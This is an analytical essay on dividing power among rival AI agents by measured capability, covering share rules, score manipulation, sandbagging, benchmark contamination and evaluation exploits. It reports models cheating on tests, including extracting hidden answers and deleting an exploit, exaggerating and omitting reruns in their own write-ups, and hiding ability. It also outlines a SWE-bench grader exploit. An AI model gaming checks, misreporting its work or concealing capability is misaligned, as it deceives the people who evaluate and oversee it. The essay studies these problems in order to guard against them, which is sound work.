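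| Ratio rule with a cap of 62 | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Damped rule, halfway between the ratio rule and an even split | 55 | 56.8 | 1.8 |
| Steps: 60 units for any ratio from 55% to 65%, then 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The step rule moves the incentive to the edges of the steps rather than removing it. If A's score were 74, its ratio would be 64.9%, and one extra point would bring it 10 more units. Members near an edge would dispute every point. If A didn't know B's score, it couldn't tell how close it was to an edge, and its expected gain from an extra point would be about the same as under the ratio rule. Steps are probably most useful for ignoring small changes that might be measurement error.

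A cap removes the reward for scoring above it. Between two members, a cap of 62 units on A is also a floor of 38 for B, and B has no reason to raise its score while that score alone would give it less than 38. Caps and floors can also make an agreement unstable. In the running example, A loses 5 units in a conflict, so once A has more than 67% of the combined strength, it would get more from conflict than the 62 units it is allowed.

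Damping has a similar limit. Suppose A has a percentage p of the combined strength and the rule gives it 50 + β(p − 50) units, so that β = 1 is the ratio rule and β = 0 is an even split. A will stay only if it gets at least p − 5 units, so β must be at least 0.5 at 60/40, 0.75 at 70/30 and about 0.83 at 80/20. The more unequal the members are, the less they can damp the rule. They could instead damp towards a split that already reflects their strengths, such as last year's, which would leave more room as long as the strengths hadn't changed much.

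### Strength that can be hidden but not faked

So far A could claim any score it liked. Some tests make this impossible, because an agent can't produce the solution to a problem it can't solve. It can still deliberately fail a problem it can solve, so these tests allow one-sided imitation, in which a strong agent can pass for a weak one but not the reverse.

The idea goes back to Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986), which studies an agent whose available messages depend on its true characteristics. The paper works out when the revelation principle, on which van Damme and Lang's theorem relies, still holds in such cases. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems whose abilities and preferences are both unknown. It treats a test result as a certificate that an agent can withhold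 but can't forge. It also assumes that an agent that can pass for a weaker one can pass for anything the weaker one can. Under these assumptions, it proves its own revelation principle.

In their example about sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's real ability, an AI system observes the state of the world, a number between 0 and 1, and then picks an action. The human wants the action to equal the state, but the AI wants it to be higher by some amount, its bias. The AI can't take any action above its capability c. Before the AI acts, the human tests it and uses the result to set a limit on its actions. The AI can certify any capability up to c but none above it, so the limits produce honest test results only if they never fall as certified capability rises. If a lower result brought a looser limit, a capable system would aim for the lower result.

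How much testing helps here depends on how bias varies with capability. If the human knew the capability c and the bias b, the ideal limit would be the lower of 1 − b and c. In one case that Bergemann and colleagues plot, the bias is 0.4c − 0.1, so more capable systems are more biased. The ideal limit is 0.78 for a system with capability 0.8 but 0.70 for one with capability 1, so the stronger system would pass itself off as the weaker one to get the looser limit. The human can do no better than to set one limit for all systems, and the test is useless. When the bias is 0.5 − 0.4c, the ideal limit rises from 0.80 to 0.90 between the same two capabilities, and the human does as well as if they already knew everything about the system.

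A similar argument seems to hold for shares, though this is an inference. The example has one agent and one designer who sets the terms, while an agreement among rivals has several agents and no designer. If a member's share never falls as its certified score rises, hiding ability can't increase its share. The ratio rule, the difference rule and all the rules in the table meet this condition whatever the other members score, so the number of members matters less than one might expect.

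This also makes van Damme and Lang's theorem less applicable, because it assumes that agents can make any claim. A member with a strength of 40 can't certify 50, so the agreement doesn't need the threat of conflict to deter that lie. With perfect one-sided imitation, the rule could be very steep without encouraging falsely high or falsely low scores.

The argument fails if high scores bring restrictions as well as larger shares. Suppose any member that scores above 55 must accept restrictions that leave it 4 units worse off per period. If A shows its full score of 60, it gets 60 units and keeps 56. If it holds itself to 55, it gets 55/95 of the total, or 57.9 units, and faces no restrictions, so it will sandbag. B may not complain, because its share rises by 2.1 units, even though A is stronger than B thinks and has escaped restrictions that were presumably meant to protect B.

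The share minus the burdens that come with a score must therefore never fall as the score rises. If dues rise smoothly with the score, they have to rise more slowly than the share, which at A's honest score means by less than 0.4 units per point. If an agent loses something by showing an ability, perhaps because doing so gives away a method, keeping the share flat isn't enough, and it has to rise by more than that loss. An agreement that gave its strongest members both the largest shares and the tightest controls would have trouble meeting this condition.

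### Scores that can be manipulated

Many tests can be gamed, and then a steep rule does harm. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse a designer who wants to match what each agent receives to some hidden quality, as a search engine tries to rank websites by relevance. In their model, an agent's observed score is

x = η + mβγ,

where η is the score it would get without any gaming, γ is its skill at gaming, m is how easy the scores are to manipulate, and β is the slope of the designer's rule. The agent receives βx plus a constant. A steeper rule makes gaming more profitable, so agents do more of it.

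If an agent adds 10 false points to its score under a slope of 1, its allocation is 10 units too high. With a slope of one half, it adds only 5 points and each counts for half as much, so the error is 2.5 units. But a flatter rule also reduces how much real differences between agents affect their allocations, so the best slope balances the two effects.

In Frankel and Kartik's numerical case, m is 1, and true quality and gaming skill are unrelated and have the same variance. If the constant corrects for average gaming, the average squared error, as a multiple of the variance of true quality, is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

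| How the designer picks the slope | Slope | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the scores | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes nobody will game them | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates until the rule fits the gamed data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best slope | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Trusting the scores completely is as bad as ignoring them. Most of the improvement comes from allowing for gaming, and lowering the slope from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts the remaining error by only about 9%. The lower slope helps because 0.68 is the best slope for the data it generates, so going slightly below it loses very little information while reducing gaming. If scores were twice as easy to manipulate, the best slope under the same formula would be about 0.42.

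Keeping to the best slope takes some discipline. Once agents have responded to a slope of 0.59, their scores are accurate enough to justify one of 0.74, but raising the slope would bring the gaming back. Among rivals, the member with the highest score would have every reason to point out that the scores justify a steeper slope, and it would be right about the data. The slope would therefore have to be part of the original agreement and hard to amend.

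A flatter rule can also lead a strong member to leave. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the designer cares only about accuracy and the agents can't leave. In the running example, a slope of 0.59 around an even split would give an honest A 55.9 units at 60/40, just above what conflict would bring. At 70/30 it would give A 61.8 units, when conflict would bring 65. So the slope that would make scores most informative is sometimes too flat to keep a strong member in, which is a strong reason to look for measures that are hard to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a designer with several kinds of data should flatten the rule most for the kinds that are easiest to game.

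In their model, the damage comes from differences in gaming skill. If every agent inflated its score by the same amount, the designer could subtract that amount. The conclusion can also reverse if gaming skill is part of what the designer wants to reward. In the numerical case, this happens when gaming skill makes up more than about 38% of the target, and the rule should then be steeper than the one that fits the gamed data. This could matter for AI agents, because an agent that is good at finding loopholes in a test might also be good at finding them in a rival's defences. But skill at training for a particular set of questions is probably a poor predictor of how an agent would fare in a conflict.

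Another approach is to choose a rule that gives agents no reason to falsify their scores. *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) finds that a rule designed only to allocate resources to the right agents typically leads to falsification, at a heavy cost to the agents, even when the planner has allowed for it. The paper characterises the best rules among those that give no reason to falsify, and a condition under which they are also the best of all rules for a planner who counts the agents' welfare and the social cost of falsification. In the running example, the ratio rule meets this standard only if falsifying costs B at least 0.6 units per point and A at least 0.4. If it costs less, the members need a flatter rule or a way to raise the cost, such as audits with penalties.

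### Paying members to grow stronger

A member can also raise its score by actually becoming stronger, and this is the main drawback of rewarding strength. Suppose two equal members decide how much strength to build, each point of strength takes the same number of units to build, and the ratio rule divides 100 units between them. A member gains 0.25 units by adding 1% to its strength, so each keeps building until another 1% takes 0.25 units. By then, each has spent 25 units, half of the 50 it receives, on strength that cancelled out. With the half-damped rule, each would spend 12.5 units.

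This buildup is not all waste if the strength consists of general ability, which an agent can also use for productive work. The index also doesn't cause all of it. In the running example, conflict rewards strength at the same rate as the ratio rule, so members expecting a conflict would build just as much. The ratio rule lets them avoid the losses from fighting without reducing their incentive to arm.

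Measuring strength accurately also does not guarantee peace when members choose how strong to be. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, study countries that choose how much to arm and then decide whether to fight. When the costs of war are neither very high nor very low, every equilibrium includes some chance of war in each period, even though the countries can see each other's arms before they negotiate.

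*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) shows that an institution for settling disputes can increase arming. In its model, two players first decide in secret whether to pay a cost k to become strong. They then make demands on a prize worth 1. If the demands are incompatible, they fight, which shrinks the prize to v. A strong player beats a weak one with probability p greater than one half.

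Suppose v and p are both 0.8 and k is 0.09. In the best equilibrium without talks, each player arms half the time. Strong players demand 0.64 and weak ones accept 0.36, so war breaks out only when both are strong, which happens 25% of the time. Now suppose the players talk directly before making demands. For any given level of arms, talks that convey real information make war less likely, because two strong players sometimes agree to split the prize equally. But war between strong players was the only thing that discouraged arming. With less risk of it, each player arms more than half the time, and the chance of war rises above 25%.

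A mediator who hears each side in confidence does better. In the same example, optimal mediation reduces the chance that a player arms to about 44% and the chance of war to about 17%. When a strong player faces a weak one, the mediator proposes an equal split about 9% of the time. The strong player accepts because, without knowing whether its opponent is weak or strong, it expects exactly as much from the split as from fighting. Mediation therefore raises weak players' expected payoff without giving strong players more than they would get from war, which reduces the reward for arming. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that no other institution can do better without its own money or inside information.

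The comparison with direct talks holds only when arming costs are in a middle range, roughly 0.08 to 0.10 in this example. These results also depend on the mediator being able to walk away when both sides claim to be strong, even though war follows, and on the two sides being unlikely to reach a deal on their own afterwards.

The half-damped rule partly resembles this kind of mediation. At 60/40 it gives A 55 units, exactly what A would get from conflict, so B gets the whole benefit of avoiding it. Rules that favour the weaker member in this way should reduce the incentive to build strength, to the extent that the stronger member will tolerate them. But a public index reveals everyone's strength, while the mediator succeeds partly by concealing it. Published scores might encourage arming, as direct talks do, or discourage it by making arms visible enough to deter. Meirowitz and colleagues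 leave open whether inspections would increase or reduce arming.

### Intelsat

Governments have run at least one large organisation, Intelsat, that allocated votes based on regular measurements. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to own and manage a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat worked and examines whether a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could copy it. AGI here means AI as good as the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work.

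Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each member used the system. No satellites were in service yet, so the founders estimated future use from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of Guam, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members could take at most 17% between them, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%.

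Under simple majority voting, 50.5% of the votes gives as much control as 60.1%, and a 60/40 split between A and B would let A decide everything. Unlike with income, members who want vote shares to matter also have to set the voting thresholds. In Intelsat, fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them for good. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

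Under new agreements that took effect in 1973, each member's investment share equalled its share of total use, which Intelsat calculated every March from the previous six months' charges. Members had to supply capital in the same proportion. A member could therefore gain votes only by paying for more satellite time and contributing more capital, which made the measure expensive to inflate. A member whose use had grown could also ask for a smaller share than the formula gave it, if others were willing to take up the difference, so it didn't need to hide its use to avoid contributing more capital.

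But use is not the same as strength. In 1964 the heaviest user, the United States, also happened to be the strongest party. It could have built a satellite system alone, whereas the European governments considered threatening to build a rival and concluded that they lacked the technology. All sides expected the American lead to shrink, and the European governments accepted the first terms partly because they were promised a renegotiation. When the balance of bargaining power changed, the members overrode the measure of use in the 1973 agreements, which limited the United States to 40% of the votes however much it used the system.

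In a 2025 report, the research organisation Forethought argues that weighted votes with supermajorities could let the United States keep primary control of an AGI project while giving its allies real influence. It also notes that AGI would matter much more militarily than communications satellites did, and that the United States depends on companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands for advanced chips, which gives its allies more bargaining power than they had in 1964. The report does not specify what the votes should depend on. Forethought's later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on Intelsat and weights votes by equity in the project. Equity is hard to fake because members have to pay for it, but it measures what a member has invested rather than what it could do outside the project. An agent that had invested little but could do its rivals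 great damage would have few votes and good reason to leave.

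## Guarding against inflated scores

A steep share rule is safe only if members can't score above their real ability, which is the assumption behind one-sided imitation. But developers and models have found several ways to score high on benchmarks, the standard tasks for comparing AI systems, without the ability those scores should reflect.

Some of these methods make the agent look more able than it is, so its score would fall if it faced new tasks of the same sort under supervision. Others give the agent a real ability that barely extends beyond the test.

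### Keeping the best of many entries

LMArena's Chatbot Arena turns people's votes on pairs of anonymous answers into Elo-like ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

To measure the effect of this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, were rated 1059 and 1097. Under the Elo formula, a 17-point lead is worth 2.4 units out of 100 and a 38-point lead 5.4, which is more than either side in the running example would lose by fighting. Most of the team worked for Cohere, a developer that competes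 on the leaderboard, but anyone with access could repeat the test with identical copies.

The gap between the copies was due to chance, since each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Suppose a member enters ten equally able variants, and each score is the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single entry's score would be right on average, but the highest of the ten would on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3.1 points, too high. In the running example, that would raise B's score from 40 to 43.1 and its share from 40 to 41.8 units. A would gain 1.2 units by the same method.

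Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the effect. If the errors of every pair of variants have correlation ρ, then

average excess = m(n) · σ · √(1 − ρ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m(n) is the average highest value among n independent standard normal draws. The part of the error that all the variants share moves them up or down together, so picking the best one can't exploit it.

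Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in five variants of a small model on two tests. It was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 for the average of the two test scores, which is the kind of figure leaderboards rank by. The table applies the formula to both values, with σ = 2.

| Entries | Excess if errors are independent | Excess if ρ = 0.46 | Excess if ρ = 0.90 |
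|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few entries, so a generous limit on entries would do little to prevent inflated scores. A rival also can't subtract the excess, because it doesn't know how many variants the member tried or how similar they were.

A member can legitimately choose a variant that really is better, as long as it then uses that variant. Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the version it ranked was the one available to the public.

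Small leads are suspect even without any selection. Yang and Chen checked 394 gaps between neighbouring models on another public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that 391 were too small to be statistical evidence that the higher-ranked model was better. If shares of power were set by rank, luck would often decide which agent got more.

### Test material in training data

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training can recall them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately trained a small model on benchmark data. One copy trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. A second trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of the six benchmarks, and averaged 53.3%. A third trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples and averaged 61.2%.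 Training on the benchmarks therefore raised the average by more than half as much as training on 1.2 million ordinary examples did.

Contamination can also happen by accident, because developers train on much of the public internet. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which models fix real bugs, takes its tasks from public software projects. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), human experts revealed each task to a model piece by piece and checked whether it produced details they had not yet given it. Every model tested did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it could recall parts of the actual fix or of the tests that would grade it.

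*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much recall inflates scores by removing contaminated tasks and recalculating the scores of the ten leading entries. The scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on a related test, Multi-SWE-bench. Differences in difficulty between contaminated and other tasks probably don't explain most of the drop on SWE-bench Verified, because it was largest among the hard tasks, where all ten entries lost more than 20%.

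Members with different training data can't assume that contamination raises all their scores by the same proportion and leaves their shares unchanged. They also can't rely on each member to correct its own score. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic excludes problems that show signs of memorisation from its main SWE-bench results, while OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. Both practices seem reasonable for a developer publishing its own results, but a member whose share depended on the score would be choosing which of its successes to count.

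### Training for the test

A developer can also train a model on material that resembles the test without containing it. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with a fixed training budget, varying the share of training data from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its gains on other tasks were limited.

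The higher win rate reflected a real improvement in giving the kind of answer that Arena users like, and the model would presumably have done well on new questions from the same users. But a rival could fairly object that this skill is weak evidence of how the model would fare in a conflict.

### Exploits and outside help

Many tests of AI agents run the agent and the grading software on the same machine, so the agent can raise its score by tampering with the grading. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor that reads a benchmark's code, looks for eight types of flaw, and writes a program to score as high as possible without doing the tasks. The auditor found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

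On SWE-bench, nine lines of code were enough to change every test result to a pass. The testing software automatically loads a settings file if it finds one in the project, and the agent can add one that rewrites the results.

These programs show what an agent could do, and models sometimes cheat this way without being told to. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if METR discards them. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

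Counting exploits as failures seems the best of the three methods, but it catches only the exploits that somebody notices. Wang and colleagues mention an incident from Anthropic's account of its Mythos Preview model in which a model deleted its exploit after running it. Checking carefully for exploits also takes a lot of work. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, language models read every attempt, and people then checked each suspected exploit against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grading software.

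Outside help can also inflate a score. IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang and colleagues, it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fix from the project's history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%, or somewhat higher if it could have solved some of those tasks unaided. A member of an agreement might instead consult a stronger ally during the test, which would be harder to detect because the answers would be new.

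### Agents' accounts of their own results

Much of the work that would matter most to rivals, such as research, has no answer that a program can check. The easiest way to assess it would be to read the agent's own report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives some reason for caution. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. It gave each model 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access, and compared their work with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

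Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Their write-ups made these results look better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually do well by chance, which is the best-of-ten effect again. While working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. Both models also exaggerated how new their methods were.

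Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The evidence also covers only one task and two models. But the motive hardly matters for an index, because the researchers had to check each result themselves and the models' reports saved them little work. These models also had no share of power at stake.

### Whether agents grade their rivals fairly

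If self-reports are unreliable, members might grade each other instead. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, without being told which model wrote which. They compared each answer's rank from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven, which controls for quality because both ranks are for the same answer. All eight models, including those whose answers were among the weakest, favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average.

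A model presumably writes the answer that its own standards favour, so it will tend to rate that answer higher than other models do, and this may not be partiality in the ordinary sense. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200. All ten then judged the selections. In the blind test, the models no longer favoured their own selections overall once the analysis allowed for quality and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. This suggests that some of the bias in other studies comes from style or from differences in quality.

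But judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. These averaged about 4.9 out of 7, against 4.5 for selections attributed to another language model, regardless of who had really made them. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, so naming a model may not have the same effect as telling a judge that the work is its own. Rivals should still grade blind where they can, though an agent might recognise its own work and would have good reason to try.

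With two members, each could grade both sets of answers, and the agreement could use the average. Equal biases would then cancel out, but the biases probably wouldn't be equal. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% on one set of questions. The member with the more biased judge would gain, so each would want a judge at least as biased as its rival's. Unlike the judges in these experiments, members would also gain by marking others down, so it seems safer to use tasks that a program can grade wherever possible, despite the risk of exploits.

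### Rules for a test among rivals

Fresh secret tasks are the natural remedy for contamination, but good ones are expensive. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a trial in which agents worked on the questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation, and the papers' own authors graded the results and rejected both. Such tasks can also become contaminated. By the time Epoch AI had finished its study, newer models that had probably seen the human method in training were out, and GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reconstructing that method without saying so.

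Secrecy also means that fewer people look for mistakes in the tasks, and even public tests contain many. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 failures by its o3 model on SWE-bench Verified and found that flaws in the tests had caused 59.4% of them. The people who write the secret tasks can also leak them.

Letting rivals set the tasks guards against leaks, because a rival has no wish to help the member it is testing, but it does have a reason to choose tasks that member does badly. In the earlier example, A scores 80, 40 and 60 on three types of task and B scores 50, 70 and 60, so equal weights give an even split. If each side sets the other's whole test, A faces only tasks of the second type and scores 40, while B faces only the first type and scores 50. A's share falls to 44.4 units. The result has some relevance, since an opponent in a conflict would also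 attack weak points, but the test measures nothing except those weak points.

A rival could also set tasks that are hard for everyone else, such as factoring a number it made by multiplying two large primes. Requiring the setter to know the answer wouldn't prevent this. Members could agree in advance on the types of task and their proportions, and let each side strike out some of the other's choices. But a rival might still fill its quota with fifty versions of the one problem its opponent can't solve. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* describes a Google DeepMind rating method that gives a cluster of near-duplicates no more weight than a single task. The method relies on software to judge which tasks are alike, so members would have to agree on that software too.

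The selection effect disappears if each member declares one entry in advance and every result stands. Singh and colleagues recommend a weaker version for Chatbot Arena, with no retractions and a public limit of, for example, three variants at a time. Three independent entries would still add 1.7 points in the example above. A limit of one penalizes an honest member whose run crashes, but an exception for crashes could lead members to crash bad runs on purpose. Members could still test variants privately on similar tasks, though this mostly helps them find one that really is better.

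Fixed budgets stop a member from using more computation than its rival to get a better score. The budget has to cover settings too, because apparently minor ones can change scores a great deal. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public part of a test of puzzle games after the company turned on two settings, one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and one that compressed long histories. Giving all members identical settings might therefore favour whichever agent those settings suited. Letting each member choose its own within a spending limit would be fairer, but members would have to declare their settings and use them outside the test as well.

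Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise itself. Four independent runs halve the standard deviation, from 2 points to 1, and so halve every figure in the table, but they cost four times as much. Members have to fix the number of runs beforehand so that they can't stop when they like the result. Repeating the same tasks doesn't correct for contamination, because a memorised answer is right every time. It also doesn't reduce the error from which tasks happened to be in the test, so new tasks are better than repeats. Members should add them where they reduce the error most. In the variants that Yang and Chen studied, a test with 1,319 questions produced 91% of the random variation in the average score, while one with 14,042 questions produced only 9%, so adding questions to the larger test would hardly have helped.

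Testing models on real work can show that good scores don't carry over to it. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that in Epoch AI's trial with its own office tasks, even the two models at the top of its capability index fell short of the standard for an employee. Ranking models requires a more elaborate trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

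This result would be hard to fake by memorising answers, but it covers a single task and required a working day from each participant. It also reflects the performance of people and models together, while the members of an agreement would care about what an agent can do by itself. If test scores and performance on the work don't match, the members will know that one of the measures is faulty, but they may not agree on which.

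### Why narrow ability is harder to exclude

A rule against faking can name a forbidden act, such as reading the hidden answers, editing the grading software or consulting another system. An inspector with good enough records can then decide whether the act took place. Some cases are still unclear. *OWE-Bench* counts an exploit only when the agent's commands show its purpose, and its audit left out eleven borderline cases, such as running measurements through an edited copy of a checking program.

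Training for the test is hard to ban. An agent may practise software tasks because it will need to write software or because the index rewards them, but the practice is the same. A ban would require rivals to inspect each other's training and decide how much practice is too much. Retesting would not expose the problem either, because an agent trained narrowly on one kind of task will do well on fresh, secret tasks of that kind, even with one entry, a fixed budget and any number of repetitions.

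One-sided imitation may therefore hold for every task on a secure test but fail for the index. The agent really did solve the tasks, but members treat the score as evidence of general strength, and the training has made it weaker evidence. Suppose B improves from 40 to 50 on the tested tasks but on nothing else. The ratio rule raises B's share from 40 to 45.5 units, while its disagreement payoff stays at 35. A's share falls to 54.5, slightly less than the 55 it would get from conflict.

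Members could make narrow training less useful by drawing tasks from a very wide range and announcing only the range. An agent that prepared for all of it would have to become more capable in general, which is what the index should reward. But a wide test has fewer tasks of each kind for the same money, so its results for each kind are noisier. It also can't include everything that would matter in a conflict, partly because members wouldn't want to show their best methods of attack to the rivals they might use them on.

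## Guarding against concealed ability

Under the ratio rule, an agent that hides ability gets fewer units. Against a rival that scores 40, an agent capable of 60 gets 60 units if it scores 60 but only 55.6 if it scores 50. Under one-sided imitation, a strong agent can still always pass for a weaker one, and it may have reasons to do so that outweigh the lost units.

### Why an agent would hide strength that earns a share

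A high score may bring dues or restrictions. In the earlier example, a restriction that left any member scoring above 55 worse off by 4 units was enough to make A hold back. The members wrote that restriction, so they can change it. Other motives for holding back don't come from the agreement's rules and are harder to remove.

A member might hide its ability to avoid alarming its rivals. In *Known Unknowns* (2013), Debs and Monteiro find that when states can see each other's military investment, peace prevails because the threat of preventive war deters them from arming. When investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to arm secretly and present its rivals with the result, so the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it has armed. A member that has secretly grown stronger therefore has good reason to keep its score down, and because members might do this, honest members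 come under suspicion too.

Showing an ability can also reveal the method behind it. Suppose a new technique is worth 3 of A's 60 points, and B could copy it from the record of A's test and rise from 40 to 45. If A uses the technique, its share soon falls to 60/105, or 57.1 units. If A leaves it out and scores 57, B stays at 40 and A gets 57/97, or 58.8 units.

### Feigned weakness

The remaining motive for hiding ability is to keep an advantage in case the agreement breaks down. In the autumn of 1950, China wanted to stop American forces from taking over North Korea. An open mobilisation might have deterred them, but Chinese troops entered Korea secretly, and their officers could shoot anyone who broke camouflage by day. American leaders saw few preparations, decided that China would probably stay out, and advanced. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) attributes the secrecy to a conflict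 of incentives. A strong side wants to look strong while it bargains, but if the bargaining fails, it wants its opponent to have thought it weak.

In Slantchev's model, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and the other accepts it or fights. Before fighting, the second side can spend resources on extra preparation. Suppose A makes the demand, and B thinks A is equally likely to be weak or strong. In a conflict over 100 units, a weak A would get 40 and a strong A would get 80, before subtracting the 5 units each side loses by fighting. If B prepares, which uses up 6 of its units, A's amounts fall to 37 and 65. B therefore gains from preparing only against a strong A.

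In one equilibrium, a weak A always demands 55 units, while a strong A demands 76 two-thirds of the time and 55 otherwise. B rejects a demand for 76 units 75% of the time. When it does, it always prepares, because it knows that only a strong A would demand that much. B rejects a demand for 55 units 45% of the time. It doesn't prepare in that case, because there is only a 25% chance that the A making the demand is strong.

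A strong A averages 64 units whether it makes the high demand or the low one. The high demand brings it 76 units if B accepts and 60 if B fights. The low demand brings it 55 if B accepts and 75 if B fights unprepared. A weak A does better with the low demand, which brings it 46 units on average, than with the high one, which would bring it 43.

In the model, feints become rarer as surprise becomes more valuable. When B has more to lose by being unprepared, it prepares on a weaker suspicion, which leaves a strong A less room to pass as weak. Feints become more common when preparation is a greater burden on B.

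Under an index, a low test score could serve the same purpose as the low demand. Suppose A could hide 10 of its 60 points, and that this would leave B unprepared, giving A 8 more units in a conflict. A would get 55.6 units instead of 60 while the agreement lasted, and 63 instead of 55 if it broke down at once. A would gain from hiding only if it put the chance of a breakdown above about 36%. Members therefore have little reason to hide strength for this advantage unless they expect the agreement to fail, in which case their secrecy probably makes failure more likely.

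### Proof that destroys what it proves

When A is strong in Slantchev's model, it has no way to prove it. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that if A had a free and credible way to do so, it would no longer feign weakness. In the example, A would show its strength, demand 76 units and get them for certain, which is better than an average of 64.

Armies have sometimes proved their strength by showing it to the enemy. At Munfordville, Kentucky, in 1862, Confederate officers told the Union commander, John Wilder, that an overwhelming force surrounded him. He had heard similar claims before and had beaten off the attack that followed, so he asked to see the army. A Confederate general rode along the lines with him and let him count the guns, and Wilder surrendered. A secure test could provide similar proof of capability in an agreement between AI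 agents.

Lindsey's main argument, though, is that sides may keep secrets even when proof is free and credible, because some strength works only while the opponent doesn't know about it. Suppose A has found a way into B's systems that would bring A 80 units in a conflict if B didn't expect it, and 40 if B did. If A demonstrates the method, B prepares for it and the two settle at about 40 for A. If A attacks without revealing it, A gets 75 after subtracting its losses from the fighting.

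Weak sides can gain from secrecy too. In 1943 the Allies planned to invade Sicily, but they led German commanders to believe that an army in the eastern Mediterranean was ready to attack Greece, which they had no realistic plan to do. The Germans moved forces away from Sicily. In Lindsey's model, overestimating an opponent can also lead to war, because a side that guards against attacks its opponent can't make has fewer forces to meet the real one, and the opponent may then prefer fighting to making a deal.

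A would lose 35 units by revealing how it can get into B's systems, and no plausible increase in its share would make up for that loss. Even a very broad test would therefore miss methods like this one.

### Keeping rivals guessing

*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows how two sides that start with no private information come to create it. Each side decides how much to arm and then bargains with the other. Across a large class of models, each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Slantchev and Lindsey both start instead with one side that already knows something the other doesn't.

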